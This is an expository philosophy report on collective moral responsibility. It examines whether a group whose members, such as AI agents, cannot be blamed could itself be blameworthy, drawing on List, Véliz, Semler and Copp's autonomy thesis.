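# Whether a Collective of Non-Responsible Members Can Itself Be Morally Responsible

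## What moral responsibility and group agency are

Collective moral responsibility is the blame or praise that a group deserves for what it has done, as distinct from anything its members deserve. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it exists. Those who believe it does usually have in mind companies, states, courts or churches, all of which are made up of human beings who can tell right from wrong. It is much less clear whether a group needs such members to be responsible. One can imagine a group whose members all lack the capacities that blame requires, but which still gathers information, forms policies and carries them out as a company does. Whether that group could deserve blame depends on what responsibility requires of an agent, and on how far a group's capacities are determined by what its members are like.

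### Responsibility, causation and liability

To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fit target of praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, anyone who judges a person responsible attributes certain powers and capacities to that person, and believes that the behaviour came from using them in the right way. Most of the literature deals with blame, partly because many philosophers think that blameworthiness exposes a person to sanction. "Responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when someone says that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poorer one. That claim is about what the country ought to do, and leaves open whether it deserves blame for anything.

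An agent can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. A young child, for example, does not yet have the capacities that responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has those capacities, but she may well be blameless if she had no reason to expect the explosion. The child has an exemption, which covers everything the child does, while the adult has only an excuse for this one act. A non-responsible member of a group is exempt in the same way as the child, because it lacks the capacities it would need to deserve blame for anything.

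The law can make someone pay for a harm without finding anyone at fault. Under strict liability, which already applies in some industries, such as food production, an owner or operator is liable for damage even if nobody intended it or was careless. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) proposes a similar regime for artificial systems that do not qualify as responsible agents. He also reports a referee's suggestion about negligence law, which judges conduct by an objective standard. Under that standard, a court might find that a machine acted unreasonably, even though it could not grasp moral reasons, and might then hold its owner liable. A court can therefore fine a company or order it to compensate victims without settling whether the company is morally responsible.

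### What an agent needs before anyone can blame it

List starts from a thin notion of agency. He defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, has desires about how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. For example, his belief that there is tea in the kitchen and his desire for some together explain why he goes to get it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, grants that one can read even a thermostat as an agent of this sort, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature, and regulates the heating to bring the two together, though nobody blames a thermostat for a cold room.

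Fitness to be held responsible, a phrase List takes from Philip Pettit, requires much more. He sets three conditions.

1. Moral agency: the agent can judge its options right or wrong and can respond to those judgments. A fox that raids a henhouse pursues its goal with some skill, but it cannot ask itself whether it may, and so the farmer mends the fence and does not reproach the fox.
2. Knowledge: the agent has the information that it needs to assess its options morally, or at least reasonable access to it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial fails this condition, unless she could easily have discovered the error.
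3. Control: the agent can choose between its options. A driver whose arm jerks the wheel during an unforeseen seizure does not choose to leave the road.

List takes these conditions to be necessary and jointly sufficient, and he acknowledges that their sufficiency is an assumption. The assumption matters because none of the conditions mentions feeling, and List himself denies that there is anything it is like to be a company. If an agent had to be able to feel guilt, or feel anything, to be blamed, his own account would imply that no company could be blamed.

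### Group agents, crowds and joint action

A group agent is an organized collective that meets the conditions for intentional agency in its own right. Most collections of people do not. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre in which people get hurt though no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. The crowd caused the injuries, but it had no view of the situation and no goal. Peter French, whose work on corporate responsibility List treats as the classic source, distinguishes an aggregate, which is just a collection of people, from a conglomerate, whose identity consists of more than the identities of its members. Unlike a crowd in the street, a club or a nation can outlive all its current members.

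People who act jointly are a harder case, because they do have a plan. Two friends carrying a sofa downstairs each intend that they move it together, and their detailed plans fit, with one going backwards while the other calls out the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Michael Bratman's account of shared intention requires only these interlocking intentions and each person's knowledge of them, so the friends do not form a third agent. List says that workers on strike do not form a further agent either, although he adds that group agents often rely on joint action to get things done.

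Virginia Held considers strangers who watch a beating that they could have stopped together. She thinks even this random collection can be blamed for failing to turn itself into a group that could act. But she also thinks that blame for a random collection passes to each person in it, while blame for an organized group need not pass to anyone. Her bystanders are therefore not a counterexample to the distinction between the two, since the failure is that of people who were already moral agents.

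List argues that we have reason to believe companies and states are agents. Social scientists cannot explain what certain organized collectives do without ascribing intentional agency to them, and if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. For example, economists model the firm as a maximizer of expected profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players.

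Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of a group's attitudes was metaphor. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that most industrial workers are. List accepts this for the working class, which has no decision procedure. But a company or a court does have one, and it can commit the group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In such cases, a claim about the group's view can't be shorthand for what most members think. The argument's first premise is more open to challenge. Economists find it useful to treat a firm as an agent, but this doesn't show that they have to, and List admits that some of the models are simplistic. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that groups have intentional agency, which a fox also has.

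To show that companies can be moral agents, List points to the compliance departments and ethics committees that many well-organized companies have. Through these, a company can judge what is permissible and act on that judgment. An outsider can also challenge such a company with moral reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls conversability. Large firms have no special difficulty getting access to information. On control, List argues that if a board considered a safer course and dismissed it, the company could have acted otherwise, and its decision made the difference to what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this part of the case is incomplete. In their joint book, List and Pettit argue only that control is no more puzzling in groups than in individuals, and defenders of corporate blame still need to explain what a group's control consists in. Kendy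 Hess and Kenneth Silver have since tried to explain it through the group's sensitivity to reasons.

### Functionalism

The idea that a company could judge or intend relies on functionalism, a theory of minds in general. It holds that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with a deliberately crude account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. In humans, the activity of certain nerve fibres may play this role. If something quite different plays it in a Martian with a silicon body, the Martian is in pain too. Philosophers call pain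 multiply realizable because different physical states can play its role, much as one program can run on different machines.

List applies the idea to agency and distinguishes three kinds of hardware for it: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in group agents. He even classes group agents as artificial intelligences. It would follow that what a collective can do depends on whether its members fill the right roles, not on what they are made of or what they are like individually.

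The best-known objection to functionalism comes from Ned Block. He imagines the population of China passing messages by satellite to reproduce, briefly, the functional organization of one human mind. Block thinks this system would feel nothing beyond what the individual people felt, so a sensation must involve more than its functional role. Some functionalists answer that this intuition is a prejudice against minds with scattered parts and slow reactions. The dispute is unresolved, but it is mostly about felt states. A functionalist account of beliefs, goals and judgments could be correct even if Block is right about sensations, unless thoughts too have an essential felt quality, as some philosophers maintain. Block's objection therefore counts against the idea of a blameworthy collective only to the extent that blameworthiness requires feeling.

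### Three claims that cannot all be true

With these concepts in hand, it is possible to state the problem as a conflict between three claims, each of which has some appeal:

(a) Some human organizations are blameworthy in their own right.

(b) The internal organization that makes them blameworthy is sufficient for blameworthiness, and non-responsible members could realize it.

(c) No collective made wholly of non-responsible members is blameworthy.

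This report uses the trio to sort positions, and it is not an argument from the literature. The three claims conflict. Suppose a ferry company is blameworthy, as (a) allows. By (b), its internal organization is enough to make it blameworthy. There could be a second company with the same organization but only non-responsible members. That company would also be blameworthy, which (c) rules out. This reasoning works only if (c) covers possible collectives as well as existing ones.

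The ferry company is real. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Cases like this draw people to (a). But they do not prove it, as List himself insists, because it may be an unfortunate fact about morality that some harms exceed the blame that can be assigned for them.

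Individualists reject (a). R. S. Downie argued that collectives make no moral choices and so can have no moral faults, and Jan Narveson argued that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. Matthew Baddorf reaches the same conclusion from the premise that collectives lack consciousness. Hakli and Mäkelä deny moral responsibility to both robots and collective agents. For an individualist, a collective of non-responsible members is not blameworthy because no collective is. The puzzle therefore arises only for those who reject individualism, which is a coherent view. An individualist can still blame the managers who ran the ferries and the directors who tolerated the sloppiness, each for their own part, but will accept that this blame may add up to less than the harm seems to warrant.

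Someone who accepts corporate blame but finds a blameworthy collective of non-responsible members absurd has to reject (b). They can deny that organization is sufficient, but then two companies might have identical rules, committees and lines of command, and only the one with moral agents on its staff would be blameworthy. Or they can grant that organization suffices and deny that non-responsible members could ever realize it. This second option is tempting in the case of an ethics committee. If the committee's job is to judge whether a plan is wrong, then whatever does that job would seem to be a moral judge already, and so morally responsible. A defender of (b) must therefore hold that the job divides into smaller ones, none of which calls for moral judgment.

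David Sosa's remark that a group's mind is some sort of construct from the minds of its members points towards rejecting (b). So does a referee's worry, put to List, that an organization may respond to moral reasons only because, and only to the extent that, some of its members do. List replies that the company's conversability is what counts, however the company achieves it, and that different mechanisms could achieve it. His reply leaves the possibility open without describing a mechanism, and he did not claim in 2021 that anyone had built a truly conversable machine.

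Functionalists would naturally reject (c). List does not discuss groups of non-responsible members, but he sees no barrier in principle to a responsible agent with electronic hardware, and he would have trouble explaining why a group made up of such members could not be responsible too. Still, (c) is attractive when we imagine dealing with such a group. Suppose every employee of a ferry company can follow the rule book, count passengers and report a fault, but none can see why it matters that people drown. The bereaved could write to the company and get answers, perhaps apologetic ones, but no one who worked there would understand the complaint. Anyone who rejects (c) has to say either that the company as a whole could understand it, or that an agent can deserve blame without understanding why what it did was wrong.

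## Why some members are not responsible

The imaginary ferry workers cannot see why it matters that people drown, and lacking that one capacity is enough to make them non-responsible members. Whether a member is responsible depends on what it is able to do, whatever it knew or intended on a given day. Philosophers dispute which capacities blame requires, so two of them can agree on every fact about a member and still disagree about whether it is responsible.

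Much of the literature on exemption starts from P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that to hold people responsible is to see them as proper targets of resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar reactive attitudes. He exempted young children and people with certain mental disorders. According to Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), the standard justification is that they lack the capacity to take part in interpersonal relationships and so to contribute to the moral community, and the same reasoning would exempt non-human animals. Paul Russell explains that we take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards exempt agents. We treat them as objects of social policy and do not try to reason with them.

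### Excuses, exemptions and the absence of agency

Suppose a bookkeeper pays a forged invoice, and the money goes to bribe an official. She can tell that bribery is wrong, but she has an excuse because she didn't know what the money was for and would have refused to pay if she had. Coercion can also be an excuse. In *AI and the future of IR*, an article on moral agency in world politics, Toni Erskine (2024) describes a soldier who shoots a civilian because someone is holding a gun to the soldier's head. The soldier knows what she is doing, but she can't refuse without risking her life.

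A guard dog that bites a visitor is exempt, like the fox in the henhouse, because no further information would lead it to ask whether the bite was justified. A neuron, by contrast, fires when its inputs are strong enough and has no goals or view of its surroundings. It meets the definition of a non-responsible member only trivially, because there is no agent to exempt.

A person can have an excuse throughout her career without having an exemption. List says that people who have been brainwashed or trapped without access to information may fail his knowledge condition. A company could keep each employee ignorant of what the others were doing, so that each had an excuse for everything she contributed. But she would still have the capacities that blame requires, which a dog lacks. If someone told her the truth, she might resign or call the police.

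An argument about one kind of member may not carry over to another. Even if a company can be blameworthy when all its employees have excuses, a company staffed by exempt members might not be. Excused employees still judge right and wrong, and the company may have relied on their judgment when it wrote its rules. Similarly, a person can deserve blame though none of her neurons does, which shows that a responsible whole can have non-responsible parts. But this may not extend to a group of dogs, because dogs have goals that could compete with the group's, while neurons have no goals that could compete with the person's. Conversely, anyone who argues that a group of toddlers can't be blameworthy simply because no toddler understands wrongdoing has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't exempt every person, since no neuron understands wrongdoing either.

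Who is exempt from responsibility also depends on how much we require of a moral agent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998) contrasts a Kantian sense, which requires an inner life and an enduring self, with a weaker sense drawn from Hume. On the Humean view, people deserve blame for the misery they cause if their conduct stems from lasting character traits, and groups can have such traits too. This standard seems too weak to determine who is exempt, because a bad-tempered dog also has lasting traits. The entry also notes that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, without thinking that it deserves to suffer. So addressing moral language to something, or punishing it, does not show that it is responsible.

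### Moral zombies

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text. Philosophers have given four reasons for exempting such programs from moral responsibility: they have no moral understanding, they feel nothing, they lack autonomy, and they have nothing to lose from punishment. Each reason can be given on its own, although one argument often combines several.

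Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, derives the other three from the absence of feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that behaves as we do but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologizes, all without feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are already something like moral zombies in some of their functions, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail but have no experiences.

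Véliz argues that moral agents must be answerable to others, so they must be able to respond to moral reasons as reasons. To do that, they have to understand why the reasons matter. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing from experience what pain is like, and a being that feels nothing cannot know this. Suppose you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it hurts. It moves, but Véliz doubts that your pain was its reason for moving. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, she thinks it is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. She thinks agents need some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of every kind. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathize with a woman in labour.

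Some of Véliz's supporting claims fit the software of 2021 better than today's. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This is true of a spam filter, but a user can now object to a language model's plan and get a different plan back. Véliz could say that the objection worked as one more instruction, so the example doesn't refute her. But her case now has to rest on her claim about feeling, because behaviour alone no longer shows that algorithms can't be persuaded.

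Jen Semler (2025) gives the most developed reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She argues that a being could have four capacities central to moral agency without any experience: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. On action, she points out that many ordinary beliefs and desires have no particular feel. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling any desire for it. On concepts, she distinguishes the concept of pain that we apply to ourselves from the one we apply to others. A being with only the second concept would not know how pain feels, but could know that people want to avoid it, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what they do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

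She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an option, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. For example, if a man's faster route home would involve injuring a bystander, he must notice the likely injury, count it against that route, and be able to take the other one. For understanding, she borrows Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case. None of these obviously requires feeling.

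The main question is whether these abilities can amount to understanding without some minimal experience of pain behind them. Semler argues that experience matters less to understanding than we suppose, since we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But we know what our own suffering is like, and may be reasoning from that. Semler concedes that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that her claim about beings with no consciousness is partly speculative.

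Semler's reply on motivation is weaker. She notes that most philosophers reject the view that we act only for our own pleasure, and infers that moral motivation doesn't need felt states. But a person can be moved by felt compassion without seeking pleasure, so Véliz can reject that view too. Semler's appeal to a functional account of desire is better. On that account, a state counts as wanting others to be well off because of what it leads one to do. She shows that Véliz assumes the crucial link between feeling and understanding without establishing it, but she doesn't show that a moral agent without feeling is possible. Semler treats her conclusion as at least a shift in the burden of proof.

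Véliz also argues that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame and become more reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it isn't evidence about whether they are. List cautions that we can't infer that a company is responsible just because blaming it would account for the rest of the harm, and the same applies to machines. Blaming a machine also need not reduce anyone else's responsibility, since, as Erskine observes, an agent's responsibility need not shrink because others are responsible too.

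### What tests of moral judgment can show

Even if feeling is unnecessary, an AI agent could still be exempt because it doesn't understand morality. Semler doesn't claim that existing systems understand it, and she says simple chatbots are not moral agents. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that trying to build ethics into machines rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. Véliz has a related worry about rules. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it never to make them cry, which would stop it from vaccinating children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but unforeseen cases will remain. Semler answers that this is a problem with one way of programming machines. List describes another, in which engineers train a system on many examples of moral decisions and let it extrapolate. He expects this to imitate human judgment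 better but says it makes the system's reliability harder to verify in advance.

List treats whether a given system meets his conditions as an empirical question, and it is fairly clear what a test would involve. Semler gives the example of an agent dividing money between two people. A tester could give a language model this case, then add that one person had stolen from the other, and see whether the division changed. The division should not change if the tester merely swaps their names. The tester could then give the model control of an account and check whether its payments match its verdicts. This step is essential because List's condition of moral agency requires an agent to make moral judgments and respond to them. A system that condemns theft in a questionnaire but transfers stolen money when asked meets at most the first part of that condition.

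Good results on such a test would be evidence that the system has the abilities Semler describes, especially if the cases were new. Language models train on much moral discussion, so a correct verdict on a familiar dilemma may be mostly recall. But no result could satisfy Véliz, since a moral zombie would by definition do as well as a human. Poor results in unfamiliar cases would support her claim that machines follow proxies for morality, but would not show that they fail because they lack feeling.

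Mistakes alone would not show that a system is exempt from moral responsibility. Erskine, following Onora O'Neill, points out that we count most adults as moral agents even though their rationality and understanding are limited. It would be stronger evidence for exemption if the system's decisions stayed the same whatever moral reasons anyone gave it, or changed just as readily in response to irrelevant ones.

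### Autonomy and sanction

Erskine counts most states and transnational corporations as moral agents, so she does not think moral agency requires consciousness or emotion. She thinks a moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its actions and their likely outcomes, evaluate its reasons, and act on the result. In her view, machines lack reflexive autonomy. A machine would have this only if it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it, genuinely choose to do otherwise, and act on reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships and can find and fire on targets without human help, merely reacts. Until a machine can do more than react, Erskine regards its plans as those of its engineers and operators, and the machine as their tool. She adds that a machine with reflexive autonomy would be able to choose to violate the laws of war, a consequence that enthusiasts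 for ethical weapons tend to miss.

List sees no barrier in principle to a responsible machine, but this is only a limited objection to Erskine's view, since she leaves that possibility open too. A more serious problem is that her criterion may be too strict. No human being can inspect and rewrite the workings of her own brain. If reflexive autonomy requires something like that, adults fail the test, and Erskine's own modest threshold for humans is a reason not to read it so strictly. If it requires only that an agent can reconsider its plans and principles in the light of reasons, a machine might meet it without access to its own code. List adds that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults, so having a designer does not by itself make a machine's actions the designer's. Some philosophers object that an agent cannot truly control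 its conduct if other people engineered its values, but that objection is about the origin of the values and would apply even to a machine that could reflect on them.

The remaining ground is that machines cannot be punished. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because only a being that values freedom can lose anything by confinement. List quotes an earlier argument by Sparrow about autonomous weapons, that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. But someone can be to blame even if we cannot punish them. For example, a murderer who dies in the act is still to blame for the murder. Semler makes a similar distinction about praise. If we praise someone to make them happy, praising a being without feelings is pointless, but that being may still have acted well for the right reasons and so be praiseworthy.

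If an agent had to be able to suffer to deserve blame, companies could no more deserve it than machines could. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* remarks that even God could not send the International Monetary Fund to hell. But a company can lose its assets or its operating licence, and with them its means of pursuing its goals. Whether an AI agent could lose anything comparable depends partly on what we let it own and partly on whether frustrating its goals counts as a loss to it.

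Each ground therefore raises a different question about a group of AI agents. A group could have assets and a licence to lose even if its members owned nothing. It could also have procedures for reviewing and rewriting its members' instructions, which might give it a reflexive autonomy that none of them has. It is harder to see how the group could understand why drowning matters if each member handled only part of the question, though the abilities Hills describes look like tasks that several members might divide. Feeling is what a group is least likely to have if its members lack it. Semler notes that companies contain consciousness through their members, which a group of unfeeling machines would not.

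## Group responsibility that implies no blame for any member

If none of a group's members can deserve blame, then any blame for what the group does must fall on the group alone. Philosophers call a group's responsibility non-distributive when it implies nothing about whether any member is responsible. They call it aggregative when blaming the group is just a short way of blaming the people in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone who writes on the subject thinks that aggregative responsibility makes sense, and the dispute is about the non-distributive kind.

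A group can be responsible in this way even if some of its members are also to blame. But defenders usually argue from cases in which no member is to blame, because nobody can then say that blaming the group is just blaming its members.

In 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous, partly because he was outraged at blaming people for what others had done. Non-distributive responsibility avoids this complaint, since it blames nobody for belonging to a group. Lewis also held that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. This is a more serious difficulty, because it would mean a group can be guilty only if it can consider something wrong.

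### A tennis club and a train robbery

In *Collective Responsibility*, D. E. Cooper (1968) imagines a tennis club that has to close. The members paid their subscriptions promptly, the committee did its best, and everyone tried to be friendly. But the friendliness felt artificial, the social evenings were miserable, and people stopped coming. Someone who knew the club blames it for its own closure but refuses to blame anyone in it, because they all did what one could expect of them. Cooper thinks this attitude is common and perfectly sensible.

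An individualist would have trouble translating the remark about the club into remarks about people. It can't be shorthand for a list of names, because the club stays the same club when members come and go. It can't mean that every member was partly to blame, because the speaker denies this. Listing the innocent members as exceptions doesn't help, because the meaning of the remark would then depend on exactly who was innocent, and the speaker may have had no such list in mind.

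Still, Cooper allows that a detailed enough description of the members might entail that the club was responsible, but he argues that it need not describe any of them as responsible. Someone who says their stamp collection is old probably means that each stamp is old. But a stew can be delicious even if none of its ingredients is delicious alone. Its flavour depends entirely on the ingredients. Similarly, a club's responsibility could depend entirely on facts about its members without being made up of their responsibility.

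The comparison shows how blame for a group could fail to divide among its members, but it doesn't show that the club's responsibility is moral. In a reply to Cooper, R. S. Downie accepted that in one sense we cannot analyse a collective's responsibility in terms of its members', but denied that this sense is moral. In his rejoinder, *Collective Responsibility—Again*, Cooper explained that he had meant to attack the idea that people are responsible only for what blame or punishment could deter, not the link between responsibility and blameworthiness.

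Downie's doubt still applies after this clarification, because Cooper's standard for blame is so low. On his account, the club is responsible because most clubs with similar money and courts would have stayed open, even if this one could not have. He would also blame an unskilled driver for a crash that most drivers could have avoided, even if this one could not have. By the same standard, a guide dog that leads its owner into traffic is to blame if most guide dogs would have stopped. We would call it a bad guide dog and retrain it, but we wouldn't think it deserved reproach. Cooper may have described how we grade clubs, drivers and dogs, which is different from holding them responsible.

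Joel Feinberg published his account in the same year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes four arrangements under which he thought a group could be liable. In some of them the fault belongs to individuals, as when the navy cancels a whole crew's shore leave because several sailors misbehaved. But Feinberg also allowed for fault that belongs to the group itself, which is collective and not distributive.

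Feinberg's example is a train robbery by Jesse James. One armed man holds up a carriage full of passengers, who could overpower him if they all rushed at him, though he would probably shoot one or two of them first. They all hand over their valuables. No passenger is at fault, because leading the charge would take heroism, which morality does not require. Yet the passengers together had the power to resist, and Feinberg suggests that the group was at fault for not using it.

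A flock of sheep could perhaps trample a wolf if they all charged, but nobody finds fault with the flock. The passengers' collective fault might therefore depend on each of them being a moral agent. We can't infer from this whether an organized group would need moral agents as members, because neither the flock nor the passengers have any way of making decisions as a group, so neither is a group agent.

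### A verdict that every member rejects

Deciding by vote does not automatically leave a group's members blameless. Suppose nine directors vote seven to two to dump waste in a river. Each of the seven can truthfully say that the waste would have been dumped even without their own vote. List argues that whether the result would have happened without a person's act is too simple a test, and mentions a subtler one, which is whether the act was a necessary part of some set of acts sufficient for the result. Any five votes for dumping were sufficient, and each of the seven was necessary to some set of five. So all seven directors can share the blame, provided they voted knowingly and freely.

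It is harder to find someone to blame when nobody voted for the outcome. This can happen in what philosophers call a discursive dilemma, where a group's majority views on several connected questions are inconsistent with each other. List uses the example of a court with three judges, which goes back to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. The court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if, and only if, he did the thing in question, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. The judges vote as follows:

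| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No, by 3 to 0 |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three judges reject the conclusion. Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes only on the premises and then applies the legal rule. It therefore finds the defendant liable, a verdict that none of its members accepts.

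Two premises cannot produce a unanimous disagreement of this kind, however many judges there are. Each premise would need yes votes from more than half of the judges, so there would be more yes votes than judges, and at least one judge would have to accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. With three premises and three judges, the court needs six yes votes, two for each premise, and it gets exactly six if each judge rejects a different premise.

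The judges could avoid the surprising verdict by voting directly on liability, but the court would then have accepted all three premises and the legal rule and rejected what follows from them. List reports the general result that a democratic group that wants consistent views on several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one. Philip Pettit thinks certain groups come under great pressure to put their own consistency first, even when, as *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* notes, this leads them to views that all their members reject.

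The court's verdict depends on what its members think about the premises, and it can differ from what they think about liability. This leaves open whether any judge is to blame. Suppose the verdict is wrong and ruins the defendant. No judge voted for it, but any of them could have noticed from the votes that the court was about to hold a man liable whom all three considered not liable. If they had the chance to reconsider and didn't take it, they may share the blame for letting the verdict stand.

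### Copp's thesis and the objections to it

David Copp tried to describe cases in which even this kind of blame is missing. In 2007 he defended the collective moral autonomy thesis, that a group can be responsible for an act for which none of its members is responsible. His argument relies on a distinction between being responsible pro tanto and being responsible all things considered. Someone is pro tanto responsible for an act if there is a moral basis for blaming or praising them that would suffice if they had no excuse or justification. They are responsible all things considered if they still deserve that response once we have taken everything into account. For example, a driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car may be pro tanto responsible for the damage, but she has a good justification.

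Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, uses this distinction to separate two versions of Copp's claim. The weak thesis is that a group can be responsible all things considered when its members are only pro tanto responsible, and the strong thesis is that this can happen when no member is even pro tanto responsible.

In Copp's clearest example, a gunman threatens to kill a prime minister unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the authority to release the prisoner, and she does so. Her duty to keep him locked up conflicts with her duty to preserve her own life, and Copp thinks we shouldn't criticize her for choosing her life. But the government's existence is not under threat, so it has no comparable reason to release the prisoner. The government is therefore responsible for his release even though she is not.

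Copp imagines a prison board with four members. Carol votes to improve security, while Bob, Ted and Alice vote against, each for a good private reason. The proposal fails, there is a riot, and people are hurt. Copp thinks the board is to blame, although none of its members is.

Critics have answered that some member is always at fault, if not for the decision then for joining the group on certain terms, letting a bad decision stand, or designing the procedure badly. Kirk Ludwig argues that the prime minister, like anyone who voluntarily takes office, accepted that public duty comes before private interest. He concludes that she is blameworthy, although there may be no point in punishing her. Botting replies that whether an office demands this sacrifice depends on the institution's rules. This seems right, since many people take public jobs without agreeing to give up their lives.

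Seumas Miller thinks that members who take part in a decision are responsible for it even if they voted against it, unless perhaps they later dispute it or withdraw. On this view, even Carol is responsible for the riot if she lost the vote and did nothing more. Botting answers that Copp can accept this, because it shows only that the board members are pro tanto responsible. This answer is only partly convincing, because Bob, Ted and Alice have private reasons that might excuse them, whereas Carol would need a separate excuse for staying silent about a prison she believed was unsafe.

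Ludwig raises a harder case for Copp. Suppose Ted is the only member of the board and votes the same way for the same private reason. If Ted has a good excuse, it is hard to believe that the board is still to blame. But if both are excused here, Ludwig sees no reason why the board should not also be excused when it has three other members. As Botting explains it, Copp's answer is that a private reason excuses only the person who has it. This is plausible for a large organization, which ought to have safeguards that keep its members' private reasons from deciding its votes. But if the prison board had no such safeguards, someone may have been at fault for not creating them.

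Copp addresses the argument about design with a different case. A three-person university committee considers whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. Its members vote on whether he excels in teaching, research and service. A majority says yes to each, and the committee tells him so. But each member thinks he falls short in a different area, so all three then vote against giving him the post. Copp thinks the university has treated the lecturer unfairly and is to blame. To rule out blame for the people who designed the procedure, Copp stipulates that they could not reasonably have anticipated the problem.

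Ludwig replies that this stipulation excuses the university too, because we can't reasonably expect a group to anticipate what its members can't. The university may owe the lecturer compensation without being to blame. Botting objects that Ludwig merely assumes that a group shares its members' excuses. But List's knowledge condition, under which a responsible agent must have reasonable access to the relevant information, gives Ludwig's claim some support. A group can sometimes meet this condition when no member does. For example, several hospital departments might each record one minor fault, and we could expect the hospital to combine the records even if no nurse could have seen the pattern. Nothing in Copp's example suggests that the university had information like this. Copp later replied to both critics in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012).

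Botting accepts the weak thesis because of the prime minister example but rejects the strong thesis. He isn't sure that the university in the other example is to blame. In his view, whenever a group has a responsibility or an obligation, at least one member must have one too, though not necessarily for the same act. He thinks the group has its responsibility or obligation partly because its members have theirs.

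### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, is the best-known real case in this debate. It left the harbour with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. The company's captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the idea.

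These facts do not describe a group whose members are all blameless. The public inquiry criticized the company, but it also found serious negligence by the crewman, the chief officer and the captain. List says only that we may stipulate, for the sake of argument, that no individual did wrong. He also quotes a commentator who complained that the legal search for a liable individual made it impossible to give the company's sloppiness any significance.

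The disaster better supports a more modest claim, that blaming individuals may not account for all the blame. The crewman fell asleep, but a well-run company would not have let hundreds of lives depend on one man staying awake. A critic of group responsibility could blame the managers for this. But each manager may have inherited lax arrangements and trusted colleagues to deal with the dangers, which would reduce each manager's blame without removing it. The company could then bear more blame than its members do in total, though the critic will deny that any blame is left unaccounted for.

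### From members who are not to blame to members who cannot be

Everyone in these examples is an ordinary adult who can tell right from wrong. So even if the examples show that a group can be blameworthy when none of its members is, they don't show that this is possible when the members are incapable of being blameworthy. Similarly, an orchestra can perform a symphony that none of its players has performed before, but that doesn't mean it could do so if none of them could play an instrument.

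Copp's distinction helps explain how large the gap is. A being that cannot deserve blame is not even pro tanto responsible for what it does. The prime minister would deserve blame if nobody had threatened her, but removing an excuse would not make a dog blameworthy. The weak thesis therefore cannot apply to a group whose members are all non-responsible, however many examples support it. If such a group is ever blameworthy, the strong thesis must be true.

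Even the strong thesis would not be enough. It allows a group to be blameworthy when no member is pro tanto responsible for a particular act, but those members might still be moral agents whose judgment shapes how the group behaves. To get from such a group to one with only non-responsible members, the argument needs a further premise:

1. Some group is blameworthy for an act although none of its members is to blame.
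2. Whatever the members contribute to making the group blameworthy, non-responsible members could contribute too.
3. Therefore, a group made up only of non-responsible members could be blameworthy.

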